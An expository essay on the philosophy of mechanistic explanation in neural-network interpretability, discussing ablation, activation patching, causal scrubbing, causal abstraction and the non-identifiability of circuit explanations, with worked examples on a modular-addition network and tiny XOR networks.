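*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of its examples is signalling between nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing the voltage across that cell's membrane. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, drifting and binding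 are activities. Organisation matters because the molecules would not arrive if the cells were far apart.

A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps. If A leads to B and B leads to C, an explanation that omits the activity that turns B into C is incomplete.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this definition among the three most commonly cited. Another of the three is by Stuart Glennan, whose earlier definition, from 1996, required the parts to interact according to causal laws. Machamer and colleagues object to the 1996 definition because molecular biology has few such laws, and none that describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Hempel and Oppenheim required every explanation to include a general law, so they would have found explanations in molecular biology that lack one incomplete.

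Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, set a requirement that a mathematical model must meet to explain a phenomenon. Ross (2015) quotes it in full in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*. The model's variables must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between parts. Kaplan and Craver say that a model that fails this requirement only describes the phenomenon, though it may predict it well.

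The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 show the difference between predicting a behaviour and explaining it. The equations predicted the shape of a nerve impulse very accurately, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that this was not an explanation, because nobody knew what in the cell's membrane let the charged particles through. The equations became part of an explanation as later researchers discovered the channels that the particles pass through.

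Kaplan and Craver also hold that a model explains better when it includes more of the relevant detail. For a neural network, a great deal of detail has to count as irrelevant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone with the weights can write down every step of the network's calculation for a given input. This record is complete, but it is usually too long for anyone to learn much from it.

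### Answers about changes nobody has tried

Kaplan and Craver take their notion of a cause from the philosopher James Woodward, whose 2003 account also gives a way to decide which details are relevant. A factor causes an outcome if changing that factor, without disturbing the other influences on the outcome, would change the outcome. A barometer reading doesn't cause rain, because changing the reading in this way would not change whether it rains. A weight in a network is a cause of an answer if altering the weight would alter the answer.

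This account supports the main argument for wanting to know a mechanism.

1. A record of what a system has done covers only the conditions under which somebody observed it.
2. A mechanism consists of parts that each work in a regular way.
3. If somebody alters one part and the others carry on as before, anyone who knows what each part does can work out the result.
4. So someone who knows the mechanism can answer questions about changes that nobody has tried.

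Machamer and colleagues give the example of a single altered base in a stretch of DNA. A biologist may be able to predict that the resulting protein would bind more tightly, if the cell's machinery for making proteins works as usual. Step 3 similarly depends on the rest of the model working as usual, and in some language models this condition fails because other parts take over when one stops working.

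Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a case where the argument works well. CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If an apple has a label reading "phone" stuck on it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this. But researchers who examined CLIP's units found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and a person who knows about those units can predict the mistake.

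### Explanations that leave the mechanism out

Machamer and colleagues were careful not to claim that every explanation describes a mechanism. Kaplan and Craver make that claim for neuroscience, and Ross argues that they are wrong.

Her counterexample comes from models of how nerve cells fire. Cells with different kinds of channel can show the same general pattern of firing. Neuroscientists model such a cell with two variables, one for whatever raises its voltage and one for whatever brings it back down, and equations for how each changes the other. On a graph of the two variables, the cell's state moves around a loop once per firing. Neither variable stands for a particular channel. The modellers left the channels out because they wanted to know why cells with different channels behave alike, and a list of the channels in one cell wouldn't explain that.

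Kaplan and Craver can reply that the two variables only summarise what the whole cell does. Ross admits that earlier defenders of these models invited this reply by citing only how well the models predict. Zednik (2011) narrows the disagreement by showing that some explanations in this mathematical style, including one of how infants reach for objects, resemble mechanistic explanations.

Other objections concern computation. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, Egan describes explanations that identify the mathematical function a system computes and show why computing it amounts to having a certain ability. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) argues that work in computational neuroscience poses problems for Kaplan and Craver's requirement.

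The adding network gives the same answer for 100 + 50 as for 50 + 100 because it adds correctly, and the order of two numbers makes no difference to their sum. That is a good explanation, and it would be just as good if the network looked up its answers in a table, so the claim that only mechanisms explain behaviour is too strong. But we need the mechanism to explain how the network arrives at 37, or to predict what it would do if somebody damaged it.

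### Taking a network apart and rebuilding it

Kästner and Crook think researchers should study large networks as biologists study organisms. They recommend dividing an ability into simpler jobs, assigning each job to a part of the system, and rebuilding the system from the result. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, shows how an image classifier fits Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism. The image and the weights are the starting condition, the successive filtering steps are the activities, and the probabilities of the possible labels are the finishing condition.

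Kästner and Crook's main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier with some units that respond to curves. Olah's team generated the images that activated each unit most strongly, grouped the units in the first five layers by what they responded to, and followed the connections from the curve units back to the input. They found that units sensitive to small patches of edge feed units sensitive to lines, which feed the curve units. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but its algorithm takes only a few sentences to describe.

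The curve units might instead have been responding to a few familiar curved objects. To rule this out, the researchers tested the units with artificial curves in different colours, both filled and unfilled, and the units still responded. One of the team then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the description, and it responded very similarly to the original when shown the same images.

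Kästner and Crook call this rebuilding a severe test, meaning that a false explanation would probably have failed it. It is good evidence that a circuit of this design can detect curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 detects them this way, because two different designs can respond alike. The connections the team traced in the original network are better evidence of how InceptionV1 does it.

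Kästner and Crook argue that a part of a network may be a pattern spread over many units. This is their reply to a critic who might doubt that networks divide into parts with separate jobs, since a single unit often contributes to many jobs. They think researchers can find out how far a given network can be divided this way only by trying.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the network's own. A calculator is a perfectly behaviourally faithful explanation of the adding network, but it implies nothing about the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition is faithful in both ways. They add that some other explanations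 are less faithful, since a model's performance changes noticeably when researchers substitute the explanation for part of its computation.

How close a match has to be depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and suggest that someone who needs a guarantee of safety should demand more precision than someone who only wants to steer a model.

They also adapt Putnam's argument about miracles. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations respond to interventions as it implies, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the explanation were wrong. Howson's objection applies here as it did to physics. The more easily a false explanation could pass the tests, the weaker the argument is.

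Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to judge whether an activation represents something. The activation must carry information about the thing, which researchers can check with a probe. The network must use that information, which they can check by removing it. Finally, changing the activation must be able to make the network mistaken about the thing, which they can check by swapping in an activation from another input.

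### The rotation algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the full algorithm that the network uses for addition. It can be pictured with a pointer that makes *k* full turns as a number goes from 0 to 113, so each step of one turns the pointer through the angle *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network adds *a* and *b* as follows.

1. It converts *a* into the pointer's coordinates, cos *wa* and sin *wa*, and does the same for *b*.
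2. It multiplies and adds these to get the coordinates for the sum:
   cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*
   sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score
   cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*
4. It adds up the scores from all its pointers and outputs the answer with the highest total.

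For 100 + 50 and a pointer that makes one turn, the coordinates are (0.750, −0.662) for 100 and (−0.935, 0.354) for 50. The second step gives (−0.47, 0.88), which are also the coordinates of 37, so 37 gets the top score of 1.

Nanda and colleagues found five main frequencies in their network. The weights that encode the 113 numbers consist mostly of waves at a few frequencies, as the first step requires. Most of the 512 units vary with products of waves at a single frequency, as the second step requires. The sum of the five cosines in the third step accounts for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

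All this evidence comes from observing the network as it runs. It meets Harding's first condition, but activations can form a regular wave without affecting the answer. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out whether the wave affects the answer.

### Removing a part

Removing a part, or ablating it, means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the input. Researchers often use the part's average activation, or its activation on a randomly chosen input, because setting it to zero can mislead. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 whatever the input, and the next layer is tuned to subtract 10. Setting the unit to zero shifts everything after it and may ruin the answers, although the unit never carried any information. Replacing it with its average, which is also 10, changes nothing.

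When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five main frequencies, the loss rose sharply. Removing any other frequency did little harm, and sometimes improved performance slightly. They expected this pattern if the model was using rotations, but not if it had memorised the answers.

The rotation theory can also predict which mistakes a damaged network will make. An example is the simpler network described earlier, which has two pointers, one that makes a single turn and one that turns 15 times as fast.

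- Without the fast pointer, the right answer barely outscores its immediate neighbours, so a small disturbance should produce answers that are wrong by 1.
- Without the slow pointer, the closest rivals are 15 away from the right answer. An error of 15 moves the fast pointer 225 steps, which is one short of two full turns. The mistakes should therefore be wrong by 15.

If a network added decimal digits as schoolchildren do, losing the tens would tend to make its answers wrong by multiples of 10. A lookup table gives no reason to expect errors of 15. An investigator who measured only the drop in accuracy would miss this evidence.

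Ablation can still mislead about what a part does. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out in 1961 that removing a resistor may make a radio howl, but this doesn't mean the resistor's function is to suppress howling.

### Swapping in an activation from another input

In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input and record an activation, then run it on a second input and replace the corresponding activation with the recorded one. Causal tracing, which Meng and Bau's team used to look for facts about the Space Needle, is a version of this. Swapping an activation is often more informative than removing it because the theory must predict the new answer, not just that something will go wrong.

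Suppose an investigator runs the two-pointer network on 12 + 25, which is 37, but replaces the fast pointer's coordinates with those from a run on 20 + 30, which is 50. The slow pointer gives high scores to numbers near 37. The fast pointer returns to almost the same place every seven or eight numbers, so it gives high scores to 50, 42 or 43, 35 and 27. The combined score is highest for 35, at about 1.99, and no other number scores above 1.89. The network should therefore answer 35, which is not the sum of either pair.

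| Theory | What the swap should mix | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations | a slow pointer at 37 and a fast pointer at 50 | 35 |
| Ordinary addition with decimal digits | the tens of one total and the units of the other | 30 or 57 |
| A table | two stored answers | 37, 50 or no consistent answer |

This one swap distinguishes between theories that agree on all 12,769 ordinary sums. The test works even if nobody has seen the network answer 35 to 12 + 25 before. The calculation for the real network would have five pointers instead of two, but would work the same way.

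It matters that the investigator swaps only one pointer. If they replaced every activation at that stage, the rest of the computation would run exactly as it did for 20 + 30, so the network would answer 50 whichever theory was true.

### Replacing everything an explanation calls irrelevant

An explanation of a network's behaviour also implies that many things make no difference to that behaviour. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests all of these implications at once.

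1. The researchers write down which parts of the network matter and what each is supposed to carry.
2. For each part that matters, they substitute its activation from a randomly chosen input that agrees with the original on what the part is supposed to carry.
3. They replace the activations of all other parts with ones from inputs chosen completely at random.
4. They measure how much of the network's performance survives.

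In the two-pointer network, each pointer is supposed to carry only the sum modulo 113. Each sum can come from 113 different pairs, so the researchers can replace a pointer with one from another pair that has the same sum. For 60 + 90, which gives 37, they might take the slow pointer from 100 + 50 and the fast one from 12 + 25. If the rotation theory is right, the answer is still 37. A network that added decimal digits would get a different answer, because its total would be 150 for 100 + 50 but 37 for 12 + 25. Combining the tens from the first total with the units from the second would make 157, which gives 44.

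A common score sets guessing at 0% and the original network at 100%. Guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. If the original network's loss is 0.10 and the scrubbed network's is 0.50, the explanation preserves (4.73 − 0.50) / (4.73 − 0.10), or 91%, of the performance.

An uninformative explanation can get a perfect score. If every part matters and carries all the information about the input, as some explanations hold, the only permitted substitute for an activation is the original, so nothing changes. The score therefore means little unless the explanation also allows a great many substitutions.

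### Measuring agreement with a simpler algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes only those swaps that should leave the answer alone. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and others have developed since 2021, also makes swaps that should change it. The researchers write the explanation as a small algorithm and match each of its variables to a set of activations. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, and see whether the two give the same answer. The usual measure of agreement is

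agreement = (1/*n*) Σ 1[ *N*(*b*, *Z* ← *s*) = *A*(*b*, *V* ← *s*) ].

Here *b* is the input being run and *s* is the input that supplies the swap. *N*(*b*, *Z* ← *s*) is the network's answer to *b* when the activations *Z* come from its run on *s*. *A*(*b*, *V* ← *s*) is the algorithm's answer to *b* when the matching variable *V* comes from its run on *s*. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of pairs of inputs tested. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if agreement is 100% for every variable and every combination of swaps.

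When *b* is 12 + 25, *s* is 20 + 30 and *V* is the fast pointer, the algorithm outputs 35. The network scores 1 for this pair only if it also outputs 35. There are about 163 million such pairs, so researchers would test a sample.

Some pairs are too easy to test the explanation well. If *s* has a sum of 52, the fast pointer hardly moves, because 52 is 15 more than 37, and the algorithm's answer is still 37. The network's answer would match even if the researchers had chosen activations that the network never uses. A high average is therefore more convincing if they also report a high average for the pairs where the algorithm's answer changes.

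This measure quantifies the correspondence that Kaplan and Craver require, between variables and parts and between dependencies and causal relations. A high score doesn't show that the algorithm is the only one that fits, since different algorithms can sometimes score equally well on the same network.

### From 26 attention heads to a handful of channels

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues tried to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Using patching, the researchers found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name into the answer.

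To test the circuit, they replaced the heads outside it with their average activations on similar sentences about other people. The full model scored "Mary" above "John" by 3.56 on average, and the circuit alone by 3.10, or 87% as much. Then they removed the heads that copy the name. The difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads, which had been doing little, began to copy the name instead. Step 3 of the argument for mechanisms fails here. Someone who knew what each head normally does would have predicted a much larger drop, and ablation alone would have suggested that the copying heads hardly matter.

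In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all the weights were zero. Each part then has few connections, so there is less to trace. One of these networks writes Python code, in which a piece of quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One unit in an early layer detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records which kind. A later attention head uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's output to the end of the text.

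| | Naming the recipient (2022) | Closing a quotation (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 small, trained in the ordinary way | a transformer trained to have few connections |
| Main parts of the circuit | 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels | two units and a few attention channels |
| Units outside attention | left running and unexplained | part of the explanation |
| What replaces the rest | averages over similar sentences | averages over the whole training text |

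The replacement in the last row makes the 2025 test harder. Sentences about Mary and John have a lot in common with sentences about other pairs of people, including that a name should come next. Averages over such sentences preserve that information, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Averaging over all kinds of text removes it, which leaves the circuit to supply whatever the task needs.

OpenAI's researchers had an advantage in this comparison, because they built networks that would be easier to explain, while Wang and colleagues explained a model that already existed. Networks built this way need far more computation to perform as well as ordinary ones. Their small circuits show that a transformer can do a task like closing quotation marks with a mechanism simple enough for a person to follow, but an ordinary model may do it in some other way.

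## When several mechanisms fit the evidence

Interventions can rule out many false explanations of a network, but several incompatible explanations may still fit the results. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data are enough to determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. In the very small networks they studied, the explanations almost never were.

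### Two readings of a tiny network

Their first network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The problem is easier to see in an even smaller network with two hidden units. For inputs *a* and *b*, unit 1 computes 3*a* + 2*b*. Unit 2 computes 4*a* + 5*b* − 4, or zero if that is negative. The network outputs 1 if unit 1 is larger than unit 2, and 0 otherwise.

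| *a* | *b* | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If we count unit 1 as on when it is above 1, and unit 2 as on when it is above 3, then unit 1 is on when at least one input is 1, and unit 2 is on when both are. On this "one but not both" reading, the network outputs 1 when unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off. If we instead set the cut-offs at 2.5 for unit 1 and 0.5 for unit 2, unit 1 is on exactly when *a* is 1, and unit 2 exactly when *b* is 1. On this "copying" reading, the units only pass the inputs along, and the last step does all the computation. Both readings fit every activation in the table.

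We can decide between them by swapping activations. If we run the network on (0, 0) but give unit 1 its activation from (0, 1), the units hold 2 and 0, so the network answers 1. The "one but not both" reading predicts this answer, while the copying reading predicts 0 because *a* is 0 in both inputs. There are 12 such swaps between different inputs. The "one but not both" reading predicts the network's answer correctly for all 12, and the copying reading does so for only five.

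Swaps do not always settle the matter so clearly. Méloux and colleagues trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, small enough to search thoroughly, and tried both strategies that researchers commonly use.

- Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each had about 536 consistent readings on average, or 45,543 in total.
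- Others start from an algorithm and look for activations that behave like its variables when swapped. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR, and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect agreement. Both algorithms passed.

They count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If a unit only passes its activation to a unit in the next layer, a swap at either unit has the same effect, and few people would regard two explanations that differ only in which unit they name as rivals. The total of 45,543 therefore probably overstates the disagreement. But the two algorithms are real rivals, because each implies that the network computes something different on the way to its answer.

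The problem grew with network size. As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer readings, at least up to four gates. That gives some hope for large models, whose parts perform many tasks. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

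Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity should be the criterion, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more unit.

### Any algorithm on any network

To test an algorithm by swapping activations, researchers need to know which activations represent its variables. A variable is often spread over many units, so they translate the activations into new coordinates, make the swap there and translate back. They usually learn the translation from examples and require it to be linear, such as a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if researchers allow any reversible translation.

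The copying reading shows what can go wrong. Suppose we translate the four pairs of activations, (0, 0), (2, 1), (3, 0) and (5, 5), into (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the inputs. Swapping the first coordinate now swaps *a* itself, and translating back gives the activations that the network would have had for the new pair of inputs. The copying reading was right about five of the 12 swaps before and is now right about all of them, although the network hasn't changed. Translating the activations recovers the inputs, and translating back repeats the first layer's computation. The translation isn't linear, because a linear one that was correct for the first three pairs would turn (5, 5) into about (−1.67, 5) instead of (1, 1).

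Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Under four further conditions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task.

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some set of activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

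Because the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently complicated translation can look up the algorithm's answer after the swap and return activations that make the network give that answer. This resembles Block's conversation machine, because whoever built the translation has already worked out the answers.

Such translations can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm against Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on the task of naming the recipient, as in the sentences about Mary and John. The algorithm finds which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. When a small neural network served as the translation, agreement between the algorithm and the models reached 100%, even for models with random weights, which had not learned the task.

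Linear translations were more informative. In a model with 410 million weights, their agreement rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But their agreement was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear translation may contribute some of the answer.

Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear translations may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that networks sometimes store information this way. But if they allow any translation, however complicated, every algorithm passes the test. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

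Under Worrall's rule about adjustable numbers, a translation with thousands of learned weights is tested only by swaps it wasn't trained on, because the weights can be adjusted to fit the training swaps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low. The rotation theory of the adding network leaves much less to adjust, because the formula gives a pointer's position for all 113 numbers once its frequency is chosen.

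### Random networks as a control

If a method explains a network with random weights as well as it explains a trained one, its explanation is not evidence of what the trained network learned. Researchers can therefore use random networks as a control when testing a method.

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable components in transformers with random weights. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this as a warning that automatic interpretability scores can be high even for random structure. These scores measure how well a component's label predicts when the component will be active on other texts.

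A random network can score highly because the texts have structure of their own. The network responds to the word "Paris" in much the same way each time it appears, so a component could be active mainly on that word, and the label "Paris" would predict its activity well. The label would be accurate, but it would describe the text as much as the network. The control therefore shows that a readable label is not enough to establish that the network uses the component. It does not show that such components are meaningless, since a trained network might have a similar one and use it.

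The control would also have revealed the problem with flexible translations. A trained Pythia model's score of 100% is unimpressive because an untrained model scores the same.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

Researchers have published incompatible explanations of the same network. Its task was group multiplication, a generalisation of addition modulo 113. One example uses the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

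In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed a mechanism similar to rotations, in which the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed that the network instead sorts rearrangements into families called cosets. One family contains the 24 rearrangements that move the third card to the top. If one rearrangement moves the third card to second place and the next moves the second card to the top, their combination must belong to that family. A combination can be identified from enough of the families it belongs to.

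The mathematics of matrices is closely related to that of cosets, so both descriptions could fit many of the same measurements. But as *Evaluating Explanations* notes, the proposed mechanisms contradict each other, and researchers had no agreed criteria for choosing between them.

Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues addressed the dispute with a more complete description that drew on both accounts. They turned it into the kind of accuracy proof that Gross and colleagues use. The proof gave strong guarantees for many of the networks they trained, and they could not get useful guarantees from the earlier explanations alone. This is a good reason to prefer the combined account for those networks. It does not refute the earlier explanations, since a true but incomplete explanation may not support a proof, and it does not establish how the remaining networks work.

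### What each kind of evidence supports

Many disputes about mechanisms arise because people claim more than their evidence supports. To prevent this, Joshi and colleagues use a ladder of causal questions devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung concerns correlations, the middle one the effects of interventions, and the highest one counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues' main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

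| Rung | Question | A positive answer supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
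| Counterfactual | A jailbreak worked on this prompt. What change in activations would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

Activations may correlate with refusal without causing it, because an earlier layer may influence both, as the atmosphere influences both a barometer and the weather. Intervening on the activations can rule that out, but researchers usually report only the average effect. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful prompts, and 60 after an intervention. The intervention may have turned 20 acceptances into refusals, or it may have turned 40 acceptances into refusals and 20 refusals into acceptances. The average effect is the same either way, but we need to know which happened to judge whether the intervention would have stopped a particular jailbreak.

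This step should be easier for a neural network than for a patient. A doctor cannot both give and withhold a drug on the same occasion, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice with the same random numbers and change one activation. Joshi and colleagues think that such an experiment is still not a full counterfactual, because the result may depend on where the new activation came from or how strongly the researcher applied it. They leave open when the experiment and the counterfactual would coincide. Their caution seems most justified for claims about concepts. To learn what the model would have done if it had recognised a request as harmful, a researcher has to know which activations represent that recognition and which others to hold fixed.

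A successful intervention also does not show that a mechanism is unique. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them. Similarly, whether two explanations of a network can be distinguished depends on which interventions researchers can perform on it. Those who have tried only a few should claim only that the mechanism is one of a set that would respond to those interventions in the same way.

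Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half used language that a reader could take to mean more than the method supported, such as saying that a model "encodes" something that a probe had only predicted. The estimate is rough, because language models did most of the grading and agreed only moderately, and because the share ranges from 47% to 54% depending on how one treats conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues stress that the findings themselves may be sound, since many researchers use "encodes" loosely.

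### Why ask for more if the method works?

Someone who can already make a model refuse harmful requests may see no need to know whether the mechanism is unique. Joshi and colleagues accept that working methods may be good enough for exploration, but reply that success on the cases tested does not guarantee success on others. Researchers have found that edits to a model's facts can fail when someone rephrases the question, that steering vectors can be too strong or too weak on unfamiliar prompts, and that probes can fail on data unlike their training data.

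They think identifiability helps because it depends on explicit assumptions, which people can check before relying on a method. For example, one version of the sparse autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few respects, and under certain conditions it provably recovers the concepts that vary between them. But if every change from happy to sad text also changes the topic from holidays to funerals, no method could tell from those pairs which of the two a component represents. Anyone who knows this can predict that a "sadness" detector may fail on a cheerful text about a funeral, and can collect better pairs.

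They make a similar reply to Nanda's team, which wants to judge interpretability by proxy tasks. Success on a proxy, they argue, is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, the lie detector that looks for written admissions scored 90%, which is consistent with detecting either lies or admissions.

This is a strong argument for stating assumptions, but a weaker one for requiring identifiability. Joshi and colleagues say sparse autoencoder probes perform poorly under distribution shift because they fail to identify the right components. Yet in the same experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, logistic regression often did better, and nobody had shown that it identified anything. A method can therefore generalise without a guarantee of identifiability, and any such guarantee depends on its assumptions being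 true. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict failures in advance. So far they have mostly used it to explain known failures, which is an easier task by the standard of the predictive test.

### Whether the standard depends on the question

Another response to rival explanations is to accept that more than one can be right. Explanatory pluralists hold that the world is too complicated for a single complete explanation, and that scientists need different ones for different purposes. The philosopher Angela Potochnik defends such a view in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). Williams and colleagues apply pluralism to neural networks, arguing that a network need not have one correct division into parts, just as none of the levels biologists study, from ecosystems to molecules, is the only real one. The best division for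 controlling a model's outputs may differ from the best one for detecting deception.

This is persuasive when people are asking different questions, but it does not resolve the cases Méloux and colleagues found. They anticipated this reply and compared only explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level of detail, judged by the same criteria. A pluralist can accept one account of a network's training and another of its circuits, but it is much harder to accept both that unit 1 checks whether at least one input is 1 and that it copies *a*, since the two claims predict different results for the same swap.

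A pluralist has a better case when rival explanations predict the same result for every swap. For example, physicists can describe a planet's motion with Joseph-Louis Lagrange's mathematics or William Rowan Hamilton's. The two seem to describe the world in different terms but predict the same observations, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead think that no single measure can decide which of two explanations is more likely to be true. They therefore collect several "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science and define each one mathematically. Some of the most important for choosing between explanations are these.

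- Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to data nobody had when they devised it. Both readings of the tiny XOR network fit the original table perfectly, but the "one but not both" reading is more fruitful because it is right about all 12 swaps.
- Simplicity has at least three versions: the number of things an explanation names, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. These can disagree. For the adding network, the table theory names one thing and the rotation theory names five pointers, but the table needs 12,769 entries, while a few formulas describe the pointers.
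- An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus its complexity. Suppose an exception makes the data 256 times as likely, a gain of eight bits, but takes 12 bits to state. The score falls by four bits, so the exception isn't worth adding.

A critic can object that pluralism lets the defenders of any theory choose the test it has to pass. If a circuit isn't unique, they can say they only wanted to control the model, and if the circuit doesn't let them do that, they can say they wanted understanding. Almost any explanation will do better than its rivals on at least one virtue, and there are no agreed weights for comparing the virtues.

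A recent exchange shows that the worry is realistic. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that some interventions work by activating pathways that a network does not normally use, so the resulting explanations misdescribe the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that such explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the goal resolves the disagreement. That works if the goal was always control, but a claim to have found the mechanism the network normally uses is still open to Makelov's objection.

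Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version of pluralism limits this freedom. They require every mechanistic explanation to make testable predictions and to describe a causal chain inside the model, whatever its other virtues. Pluralists can also state the goal, the measure and the rivals before seeing the results, which is the practice that made Marin's forecasts of loss convincing. Even without such a record, the wording of a claim partly determines what evidence it needs. Researchers who say they have found a way to make a model refuse need only show that it works better than the alternatives, but if they say they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, they also have to rule out other mechanisms.

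## Checking the tests on systems whose workings are known

Nobody can look up the true mechanism of an ordinary language model, so when two methods disagree about it, researchers can't easily tell which is wrong. They can, however, try the same methods on a system whose mechanism somebody designed, and compare the results with the design.

### A radio for biologists to repair

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, worried that cell biologists were collecting more facts but understanding less. They had published over 23,000 papers on a single protein, p53, yet its role seemed only more mysterious. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to try a method on a problem with a known answer, so he imagined his colleagues trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred components.

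They would buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find that the music stops without the extendable aerial, and would name it the Most Important Component. Another laboratory would find radios that play without the aerial but need a certain graphite object, and would name that the Really Important Component. They would argue until someone found the switch that determines which of the two parts a radio needs.

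With this knowledge, the biologists could replace a part that had visibly burned out. But they would probably be stuck if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because those parts would look the same and have the same connections as in a working radio. An engineer could repair the radio in either case. Lazebnik attributed this to the engineer's circuit diagram, which gives the value of every component in a standard notation.

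Lazebnik applied the engineering test to what biologists learn by ablation. He invented the results, though, so his essay illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it.

### A microprocessor that runs video games

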